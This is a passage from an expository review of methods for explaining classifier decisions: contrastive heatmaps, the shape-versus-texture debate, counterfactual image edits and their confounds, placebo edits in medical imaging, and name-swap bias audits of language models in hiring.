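CLEAR Image compares the input with a generated image from a category the user chooses. For a chest X-ray that a model labels "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), it generates a healthy version of the same chest, swaps parts between the two images, and fits an equation to the resulting probabilities. On a test its developers devised, which checks whether the highest-scoring parts lie where they should, it beat methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM by an average of 27 per cent on X-rays. The method explains why the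 model's label is "effusion" rather than "healthy", but the swapped parts are still regions, each with many properties.

### Sorting heatmaps by the question

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every heatmap should come with the question it is meant to answer. It sorts questions by whether they name a foil ("Why husky?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?") and by how broad the category is ("Why husky?" or "Why dog?"). A map that highlights fur might help explain why the label was "husky" rather than "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it was "dog" rather than "cat".

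The researchers also devised a test for each of four kinds of question. To test a map of what favours class B over class A, they black out the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the image, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. If x_α is the image with a fraction α blacked out, and f_A and f_B are the probabilities of the two classes, the score is the area under the curve of

f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α)

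A good map scores high because removing the evidence for B shifts the model's output toward A. The other tests replace one or both classes with a group, such as all cars.

They tried five heatmap methods on each of four classifiers, adapting the methods to the question where necessary. The best throughout was Iterated Integrated Attributions, an extension of Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, which three of the same researchers had helped to develop. These are the scores for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection:

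| Question | Iterated Integrated Attributions | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Why sports car and not convertible? | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Why car? | 46.2 | 27.6 |
| Why car and not truck? | 36.4 | 23.5 |

Elisha and colleagues conclude that broad categories are easier to explain than narrow ones. This is plausible, since a sports car has more in common with a convertible than with a truck, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Each test combines the probabilities of a different number of classes, so scores of 46 on one test and 5 on another don't necessarily mean that one question is easier. Comparisons within a row are safer. The tests also involve a hidden comparison with black, because blacking out a black object doesn't change it. The researchers report similar trends when they use blurring or random noise instead.

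### Elephant skin on a cat

The best-known dispute about which property image classifiers use is partly about contrasts. It concerns whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by passing small filters over it, recognise objects by shape or by texture. Many researchers had assumed that they use shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 everyday categories using style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another.

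When ResNet-50 received the cat with elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent. For the whole set, the researchers ignored answers that matched neither category and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of the answers that counted. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1 per cent, and three other CNNs in 17 to 43 per cent. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. This network chose the shape in 81 per cent of the answers that counted. The preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training pictures.

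The experiment explains why a network answered "elephant" rather than "cat" when shape and texture disagreed. Few ordinary photographs contain such a disagreement. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also criticised the pictures because the textures brought colours and bits of outline with them and filled the background as well as the object, which gave the texture's category more of the image. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from around the object substantially raised shape scores across a set of 86 networks.

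Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a ratio does not show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. They also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between people's answers was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, so many of the textures were hard for people to name.

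Their results also depended heavily on the contrast class. When CNNs could give any label they had learned, they named the shape's category for 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture's for 21 per cent. When the researchers allowed the same networks only a preselected set of labels for the same pictures, the figures rose to 20 and 30 per cent. On these averages, shape's share of the answers that matched either category was 16 per cent with every label available and 40 per cent with the shorter list.

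### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced the texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives the accuracy on altered pictures as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals:

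| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Their experiment compares intact cues with damaged ones to explain why a network gave the right answer rather than failing to. Explaining why it answered "elephant" rather than "cat" is a different question, and the same network could give different results for the two. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. On the cat with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2. Suppose also that an answer on an ordinary photograph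 counts only if it gets at least 3.2 points. A filter that halves the texture score leaves 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 points, which is enough. Shuffling that destroys the shape leaves 3, which is not. The network relies more on texture when the cues conflict, yet appears to depend more on shape when each cue is damaged in turn.

In that example the shuffling simply did more damage than the filter. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that involved no neural network, and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

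1 − J(altered) / J(original)

Researchers blurred pictures to reduce texture, warped them to disrupt shape, and compared the effects at equal levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture.

Equalising the damage may not be what reversed the result. Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations, warping instead of shuffling and an ordinary blur instead of the edge-preserving filter. At the fixed settings they tried before matching the damage, four of the five CNNs already did worse with blurred pictures than with warped ones. An ordinary blur also softens outlines, so some of the loss may come from changes to shape. Their measure of damage may also miss information that a network uses, because it depends on the measurements they chose.

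The two sides also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the apparent preference for texture in the earlier experiment may have been a reliance on local shape. If so, the two sides disagree partly about what to call the property, and an experiment that varied the size of the intact pieces would be more informative than choosing between the two names.

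Burgert and colleagues also trained the same kind of network, a ResNet-50, on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Removing the colour did much more harm with medical images than with everyday photographs, and reducing the texture did much more harm with aerial and satellite images than with everyday photographs. They suggest that this reflects the categories involved. A network can rely largely on texture to tell farmland from housing, because neither has a characteristic outline, but it can't do the same to tell a knife from a bottle.

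## Can editing an image reveal which property mattered?

Removing the colour from hundreds of pictures shows how much a network depends on colour overall. To find out whether colour decided a particular label, an experimenter can edit that picture, for example by turning the red cardinal blue, and run the classifier again. If the label changes, the colour made a difference, but the colour may still have mattered even if the label stays the same, as in the red-or-round model.

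Image-editing models can now change a property such as colour in an ordinary photograph from a typed instruction. But the edit can show whether colour mattered only if it changed nothing else that the classifier responds to, as Woodward's conditions on an intervention require.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this test into a number. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0) in an image I, and a classifier f,

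CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for the average, and "do" means setting C to that value instead of looking for pictures that happen to have it. The experimenter makes a copy of each picture with only C changed and averages the differences in score. For example, one classifier had learned from photographs in which 95 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men wore glasses. It gave a face with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman, and 0.40 after an edit removed the glasses. The effect for this picture is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48. For another face and a classifier trained on more balanced data, the effect was 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02.

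Comparing pictures with and without a property can give a very different answer from editing that property. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for a horizontal bar and 0 for a vertical one, whatever the colour. In a set of ten horizontal and ten vertical bars, nine of the horizontal bars and one of the vertical bars are red, and the rest are green. The average output is 0.9 for red bars and 0.1 for green ones, a difference of 0.8 that makes colour look important. But recolouring a bar never changes the output, so the causal concept effect of colour is 0.

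Goyal and colleagues trained networks on bars like these, and on photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object. Because they made the pictures themselves, they could calculate the true effect. The table compares it with the difference found by observation alone, and with TCAV, a method that looks for concepts in a network's internal activity:

| Property | How common in each category | True effect | Observation alone | TCAV |
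|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Observation overstated the effect in every row. The network in the first row ignored colour completely, yet both alternatives gave colour some credit.

Nobody can calculate the true effect for ordinary photographs, so the team also trained a generative model to produce the pairs. The model worked well when it generated both pictures in a pair, estimating an effect of 0.59 for the most lopsided set of bars, where the true effect was 0.58. When it changed the colour of an existing picture, as explaining a single decision requires, the estimate was only 0.30. The gap was much smaller for hair colour in photographs of faces, where the two estimates were 0.59 and 0.51 and a separate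 image editor gave 0.52.

An average over many pictures can also hide how a model works. In a model that needs a shape to be both red and round, colour matters only for round shapes, while in a model that accepts either property, it matters only for shapes that aren't round. If half the shapes in a collection are round, redness has an average effect of ½ in both models. SHAP could not distinguish them either, but the results for individual pictures can.

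### Darkening a dog by degrees

In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) gradually change a property in individual pictures. They give an editing model a photograph of an animal and an instruction such as "change the fur color to black". The model generates a picture by removing noise in many steps. At each step it predicts the noise with and without the instruction, and a setting called the guidance scale multiplies the difference between the two predictions. A higher setting makes the result follow the instruction more closely. Raising it from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15 gives 92 versions of the same animal, with darker and darker fur.

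The classifier then scores every version. The researchers summarise its response with the expected property gradient magnitude:

E[|∇X|] = (1/n) Σ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

Here X is the property, Iₓ is the version in which it has the value x, n is the number of versions, and ∇ₓF is the rate at which the output changes from one version to the next. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

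Editing an image gradually can reveal an effect that comparing only the first and last images would miss. If someone's hair is changed from brown to grey and then white, an age classifier might first rate them as older and then as younger again, because some young people bleach their hair. If its probability for "young" goes 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, the first and last values are equal, but the average absolute change per step is 0.3.

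Random jumps in the output would also produce a high score. To rule them out, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs into 10,000 random orders and recalculate the score for each. If the output changes smoothly with fur colour, neighbouring versions have similar outputs, and the original order has an unusually low score compared with the shuffled ones. An effect counts as significant if the chance of a random order producing such an extreme score is below 1 per cent. A significant effect is orderly, but it may still be tiny. One model passed the test although its output changed by only 0.004 percentage points per step.

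The main experiment used three models that classify pictures as cats or dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs only, and one on light cats and dark dogs only. The second model labelled 94 per cent of new pictures correctly when the colours matched its training, but 46 per cent when they were reversed. A model that relied on colour alone would have got almost all of the reversed pictures wrong, so this one must have used other properties as well.

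When the researchers darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, both biased models changed their labels to fit the colour. The unbiased model kept answering "dog", though its score for "cat" rose. These are the property scores for that dog, and for ten dogs and ten cats whose edits the researchers had checked:

| Training pictures | Fur, one light dog | Background, same dog | Fur, ten light dogs | Fur, ten dark cats |
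|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.0006 | 0.0060 | 0.0064 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.0001 | 0.0086 | 0.0121 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.0001 | 0.0089 | 0.0108 |

For every model, fur colour mattered far more than background brightness. But on the single dog, the unbiased model scored almost as high as the biased ones. The score measures how much the output changes, but doesn't measure whether it crosses the line between "dog" and "cat". The averages over ten animals separate the models better. For one picture, the curve of outputs is more informative than the score that summarises it.

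LIME's heatmaps did not clearly distinguish the biased models from the unbiased one. Several heatmap methods highlighted the dog's head, so the models could have been responding to its shape, ears or fur. Comparing the maps before and after the edit made them easier to interpret, because their colours reversed when the fur changed.

The researchers then tested whether each method could tell when an edit would change a model's label. For heatmaps, they measured how much the map changed after the edit. For the model trained on dark cats, their own score was right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 67.7 per cent for the best heatmap method. The figures for the model trained on dark dogs were 82.2 and 67.1 per cent. For the unbiased model they were 86.1 and 84.8 per cent, and all six heatmap methods were within 0.2 points of each other, perhaps because that model's label seldom changed, so guessing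 "no change" was usually right.

The researchers found similar gaps, of about 15 points, in four networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Some training photographs of moles contained colourful patches next to the skin lesion. To test the effect of these patches, they blended one into pictures of melanoma, which didn't require an editing model. As the patch became more visible, the average prediction of one of the networks trained on these photographs changed from "melanoma" to "harmless".

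This comparison favours the property score, which is calculated from the model's outputs for the edited pictures. Those outputs already show whether the label changed, so anyone who has them could answer with perfect accuracy. The heatmap methods relied on changes in a map instead. The researchers also chose the cut-off that maximised each method's accuracy. The test shows that changes in heatmaps are a poor substitute for looking at outputs, but not that the property score can predict anything new. A harder test would use small edits to predict the effect of large ones, or edits to some pictures to predict the effect of editing others.

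### Letting doctors name the difference

Penzel and Denzler had to choose a property before they could test it. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead altered images without specifying which properties to change. They studied five classifiers that can be used to tell melanoma from harmless lookalikes, two of them from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained generative models to alter a photograph so that the classifier would label it benign or malignant, while keeping the photograph realistic and close to the original.

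Two dermatologists then compared the benign and malignant versions of each picture, without knowing which was which, and wrote down every difference they saw. Over thousands of pictures, they most often noted darker pigment in the lesion, which usually made the classifiers more likely to answer "malignant", as it would make a dermatologist. But the pairs also differed in the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots, grooves and pinkness. One app classified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

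Counting the differences doctors notice doesn't measure their importance, because doctors may overlook a subtle change that has a large effect or often record one that has a small effect. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested pinkness directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs. Pinker pictures made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to label them benign and another, Scanoma, more likely to label them malignant, which was consistent with the dermatologists' notes. The largest average change was 0.17, a substantial effect for something that a camera's settings could cause.

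The team could not check most of the other properties this way, because no available tool could reliably change, for example, the pattern of pigment alone. For those, they relied on how they had trained the generative models. An earlier technique also changed irrelevant details, so they modified it to change a property only if this moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. They think heatmaps would have missed most of what they found, because pigment, redness and colour tone overlap or spread across the whole picture. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

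### Edits that change too much

An editing model can easily change more than one property. The supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* describes asking an editing model for a darker background with the fur colour unchanged. In one picture the animal changed more than the background did, and in another the model replaced the animal. The researchers switched to a simple filter that darkened or brightened the edges of the picture. Even then, the unbiased model classified some dogs as cats, possibly because the filter had affected the dogs too.

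These mistakes are systematic. An editing model tends to change properties together if they usually occur together in the photographs it learned from. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes edits that change a person's hair colour and gender at once. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026), which measures unintended changes in edited medical images, found that these changes followed associations in the clinical data. The classifier has often learned from similar data. If an edit meant to make hair blond also makes the face more feminine, a classifier that relies only on the face will seem to rely on hair. This mistake is especially hard to notice because it produces the result the experimenter already suspected.

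More precise instructions help only to a limited extent. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) argues that a text prompt cannot specify which properties cause which, so the editing model relies on the correlations it has learned. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) compared its own method with three general-purpose editors, including Nano Banana 2, on photographs of people labelled by age, gender and beard. It found that these editors made plausible pictures but often struggled to change one attribute precisely. The comparison was by eye, and Causal-Adapter's own developers made it.

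Separating properties that usually go together also means creating unusual pictures. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tried adding beards to women's faces, a combination that is rare in the photographs it used. An existing method changed the classifier's answer in 75 per cent of cases, but the facial hair it added looked artificial. The paper's own method left the faces largely unchanged. The paper presents this as an advantage because the results stay realistic, but testing whether a classifier relies on beards requires pictures of women with beards, which the method mostly didn't produce. The artificial-looking pictures aren't much better for this test, since the classifier may be reacting to the flaws or to the unfamiliar combination.

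One way to check an edit is to measure where it changed the picture. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It edits the things a model mentions when explaining its answer, and requires enough change inside the intended region and very little outside it. This would catch a background edit that altered the dog. But like a heatmap, the check can't distinguish between properties in the same region, so it would miss a fur edit that also altered the shape of the dog's ears.

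Some experiments change the real object instead of editing its picture, which avoids editing flaws. Penzel and Denzler placed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them from every side. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, recognised them best from the side. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a study of a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe, which found that applying purple surgical ink to the skin changed the classifier's outputs. However, most properties are harder to change than the angle of a toy.

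### Comparing one edit with another

Since 2025, researchers have used image edits to audit many kinds of model. *RoentMod* (2025) alters chest X-rays according to a written description, to reveal misleading cues that classifiers rely on and to train them not to. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates how a patient's scan would look from a different scanner. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used the original Nano Banana to add a mild background pattern to photographs of eyes, and found that a classifier's probabilities changed little for most of 39 disease categories. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changed the apparent race and gender of a face while instructing the editor to keep the clothing, pose, expression and background.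 It then showed models two versions of the same photograph and made them choose one in answer to questions about income, education and safety.

Editing an image can leave faint traces, and a classifier may change its output because of those traces rather than the edited property. To control for this, researchers can use a placebo, an edit of the same kind that leaves the property unchanged. Goyal and colleagues proposed a similar check in 2019, when they tested their method on a mark that should have had no effect and measured an effect of 0.003.

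Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used placebos to test nine commercial models. They took 219 medical images with a visible lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel. In one copy of each image, they erased the lesion by filling the area with matching tissue. In another, they filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. They then asked whether the lesion was present, and calculated

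evidence sensitivity gap = share answered "absent" after erasing the lesion − share answered "absent" after the placebo edit

Requests to refer the case to someone else also counted as "absent". A model that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing would do so for both copies, so its gap would be 0. A model that always gives the same answer would also have a gap of 0. A model that always judged the lesion correctly would have a gap of 1.

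The nine models had gaps between 0.27 and 0.47. The models found the lesion in 83 to 89 per cent of the original images, but still reported it in 41 to 62 per cent of the images with the lesion erased. Some erasures were imperfect, so specialists checked 36 of them and accepted 20 as showing no lesion. The models still reported a lesion in 43 per cent of these. They must have relied partly on something other than the visible lesion, perhaps the surrounding tissue or the wording of the question. The question alone can't have been enough, because no model reported a lesion when the image was blank.

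Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images of this kind, and its gap rose to 0.76. On 103 pairs of unedited images, each from a single patient's colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, its gap was 0.24, no better than that of the model they had started from. A second version, which had also trained on unedited images, reached 0.61 on similar pairs from another hospital. A model can therefore respond correctly to an edited property but less well to the same property in ordinary pictures. Where possible, tests that use edited images should also include real pictures that differ in the same way.

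The right placebo edit depends on what the experimenter is testing. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, points out that when a classifier's score is already very high or very low, almost any large edit will move it. A tiny retouch is therefore not an adequate placebo for testing whether a forest background matters. A better placebo replaces the forest with another forest.

### Properties that nobody tested

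Even a perfect edit tests only the property that someone thought to change. Heatmaps can suggest properties to test. In *CHIME* (2022), Biswas, Corti and colleagues asked crowd workers to name what they saw in the highlighted parts of images, such as a large white object in a picture that a model had labelled "kitchen". The researchers then estimated the effects of these properties from the workers' labels and the model's outputs, without editing the images. If the workers failed to mention a property that usually accompanied the white object, the researchers could mistake that property's effect for the object's.

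A model's mistakes can also suggest which properties to test. Alavi compares pictures that a classifier gets wrong, or is unsure of, with those it labels correctly and confidently. A vision-language model describes both groups, and a language model turns the differences into candidates to test with edits. The procedure picked the right edits when it could choose from a library of exact ones. When an image generator made the edits, it still did better than ordinary training in five of six tests, though not as well as with exact edits.

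Cohen and colleagues, whose edits showed opposite responses from the "pointy nose" and "big nose" classifiers, use other classifiers to detect what an edit has changed. They alter a face until one classifier's score falls, then see which of the others respond. "Male" and "big nose" often went together in the training labels and in the predictions, but edits aimed at one barely affected the other. The labels for "pointy nose" and "smiling" hardly correlated, but the two classifiers responded to the same edits. To check the method, the team built a "smiling" classifier whose score included part of the score for arched eyebrows. In an example image, the eyebrow score changed by 0.97 points for every point of change in the altered classifier's score, compared with 0.01 for the original "smiling" classifier. The method can reveal unsuspected links, but only among properties that already have classifiers.

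If an audit misses a property, correcting the model can make it less accurate on some pictures. Suppose a model gives 1 point to the right answer for the animal's shape, 1.5 points to whichever answer the background usually accompanies, and 1 point to whichever answer the watermark usually accompanies. In a picture where the background is misleading but the watermark is not, the right answer leads by 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. If the audit finds only the watermark and developers train the model to ignore it, the lead becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model gets the picture wrong. Alavi proves that, in a simple type of model, correcting one such cue can lower accuracy on some groups of pictures in this way, but never on the worst-affected group.

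## How can the property be identified when the input is text?

Editing can also test models that read text, but the relevant properties are often harder to locate. "Could you possibly send the form when you have a moment?" is polite because it is a question, because of "possibly" and because of its last five words. It stays fairly polite if any one of these is removed. A method that removes one word at a time may therefore give every word a score near zero, even if the model responds only to politeness. Length has no specific location because every word adds to it, and a writer's apparent sex may come from many faint hints. A message can also seem rude because it lacks a greeting, in which case there is no text to highlight.

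Even when one word makes the difference, marking it doesn't show which of its properties mattered. Suppose an insurer's model decides whether to send a message to an investigator, and a heatmap of "Someone nicked my laptop last night" highlights "nicked". The word reports a theft, but it is also informal and suggests that the writer is British. If the model relies on only one of these properties, two replacements can show which. "Swiped", American slang for "stole", removes only the suggestion that the writer is British, and "knackered", British slang for "broke", removes only the report of a theft. If neither replacement changes the decision, the model relies on the informality.

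| Model outputs 1 if the message | "nicked" (original) | "stole" | "swiped" | "knackered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reports a theft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| is informal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sounds British | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Swiped" changes only the writer's apparent nationality and "knackered" changes only the meaning, so these two edits are enough. The obvious replacement, "stole", changes both the formality and the apparent nationality. Real substitutes rarely change only one property, as they do in the table. "Swiped", for example, can also refer to swiping a screen or a bank card.

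### Swapping names on job applications

Social scientists ran experiments like this on employers long before language models could process résumés. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that when they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, those with distinctively White names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they made four pairs of profiles with the same education, employment history, age and gender. One profile in each pair had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, and the researchers calculated

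gap = (share of "yes" for White names − share of "yes" for Black names) × 100

GPT-3.5, from 2023, output "yes" for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, two did so more weakly, and four had no detectable gap.

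A small average gap can hide many individual effects. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. About 2,180 of these differences favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so most cancelled out in the average. Swapping one White name for another would show how many of the differences were unrelated to race.

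Changing only the name in a text isolates the name's effect almost perfectly, but it doesn't show which property of the name mattered. A name can suggest race, sex, class and age at once. Suppose a model takes 10 points off applicants whose names it associates with poverty, and ignores race. If 60 per cent of the Black names in an experiment and 20 per cent of the White ones have this association, the Black names will score 4 points lower on average. The gap would disappear if the experiment compared only names with the same class association.

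### What else changes with the name

Results from 2025 already conflicted. An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic context to the task produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

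Some of the disagreement may come from what the experimenters changed. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same but changed the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive wording. One example described the woman as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models, including the older GPT-3.5, estimated a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got a higher average salary, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

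That figure combines the effects of the name and the wording, so the researchers varied them separately on 300 résumés. With the wording held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Male-coded wording raised it in all eight cases. But wording can differ in more than how masculine it sounds. "Technical lead" may sound more masculine than "people manager", and it may also describe a better-paid job.

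In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They changed only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This effect was at least as large as any demographic effect they found on the ranking, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

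They also found that models usually recognise the standard experiment. When given four copies of one application that differed only in the name, a hobby or the neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what the request was for, the models volunteered that it was a test of bias or fairness 89 per cent of the time. Ties in a test that models recognise can't show whether they would favour a group in ordinary use. So the researchers also mixed applications of different quality, and the models then volunteered this answer only 2 per cent of the time.

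In one of their checks, which reworded the instructions, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. Black names appeared to lower scores by 0.32 points, but comparing names on the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01. The original comparison broke Woodward's fourth condition because the choice of name was correlated with another cause of the score, the strength of the application.

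A name can also affect a decision indirectly. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. If a second model makes the hiring decision from the summary, it may respond to that language instead of the name.

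### Can anyone change race or sex alone?

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the usual interpretation of these experiments, that the two applicants differ only in race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that this makes sense only if race is nothing more than its signs, such as skin colour or a name. The title refers to a sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann holds instead that race is a social status created by slavery, segregation and other institutions, and that it shapes how people interpret everything else about a person. For example, an employer might take the same expensive school as a sign of family wealth under one name and of a scholarship under another.

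In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extend the argument to sex. They say many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Suppose one such part is that employers expect women to take time off for children. Then nobody could change an applicant's sex, in this sense, and hold that expectation fixed. Sex and the expectation would be like redness and the pixel values that make it up, which Weslake would not allow in the same causal model.

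Greiner and Rubin reply that the experiment changes the race the employer perceives, which is possible even if changing a person's race is not. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept the common legal definition of discrimination as an outcome caused by race and ask what perceiving race involves. If perceiving someone's race changes how an employer understands the rest of the résumé, the original problem returns. Sen and Wasow suggest treating race as a bundle of components, some of which an experimenter can change separately. This is more practical, but someone still has to decide which components belong in the bundle.

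Another reply is that an audit changes a signal, such as a name, and doesn't need to change race itself. Whether the name signals race depends on how society works, and whether responding to it is wrong is partly a moral question, but an experimenter can still measure the response. This reply is compatible with Kohler-Hausmann's view of race, though not with the idea that a causal test alone can establish discrimination.

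For explaining a language model, the reply about signals seems the most useful. Swapping one name for another shows only that the model responded to one name rather than the other. The case that it responded to race is stronger if a name, a dialect and membership of a society for Black engineers all have the same effect, and if the effect remains among names with similar class associations. The explanation "because of the applicant's apparent race" would then predict more of the model's answers than any explanation that mentioned only the name.

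The experimenter also has to check that the model picks up the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's ethnic group in a sample of the study's résumés. For the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, at least 98.5 per cent of the answers matched the intended group. For the White versions only 8 per cent did, mostly because the models answered that they couldn't tell. A test meant to compare a Black applicant with a White one may therefore compare a Black applicant with one whose race is unknown to the model.

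### Rewriting restaurant reviews

An experimenter can't change a text's politeness or the quality of service it describes by swapping a single word, so the text has to be rewritten. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to edit restaurant reviews, changing what a review implied about the food, service, ambiance or noise and keeping the rest. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became a review with a friendly waiter, and its overall rating rose from four stars to five. The 2,299 original reviews became a collection of 15,089 texts, each rated by five people.

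Averaging the changes in rating gives the causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues had proposed for images. The table compares the effect on people's ratings with the effect on those of BERT, a small language model trained to predict the stars:

| Change from negative to positive | People's ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 stars | +1.90 stars |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
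| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

BERT ranked the four properties in the same order as people did, but gave too much weight to service and ambiance.

The collection also provided a test for explanation methods, which had to predict these effects without seeing the rewritten reviews. Most did worse than a simple method that found a real review of another meal with the desired combination, such as good food and good service, and compared the model's outputs for that review and the original.

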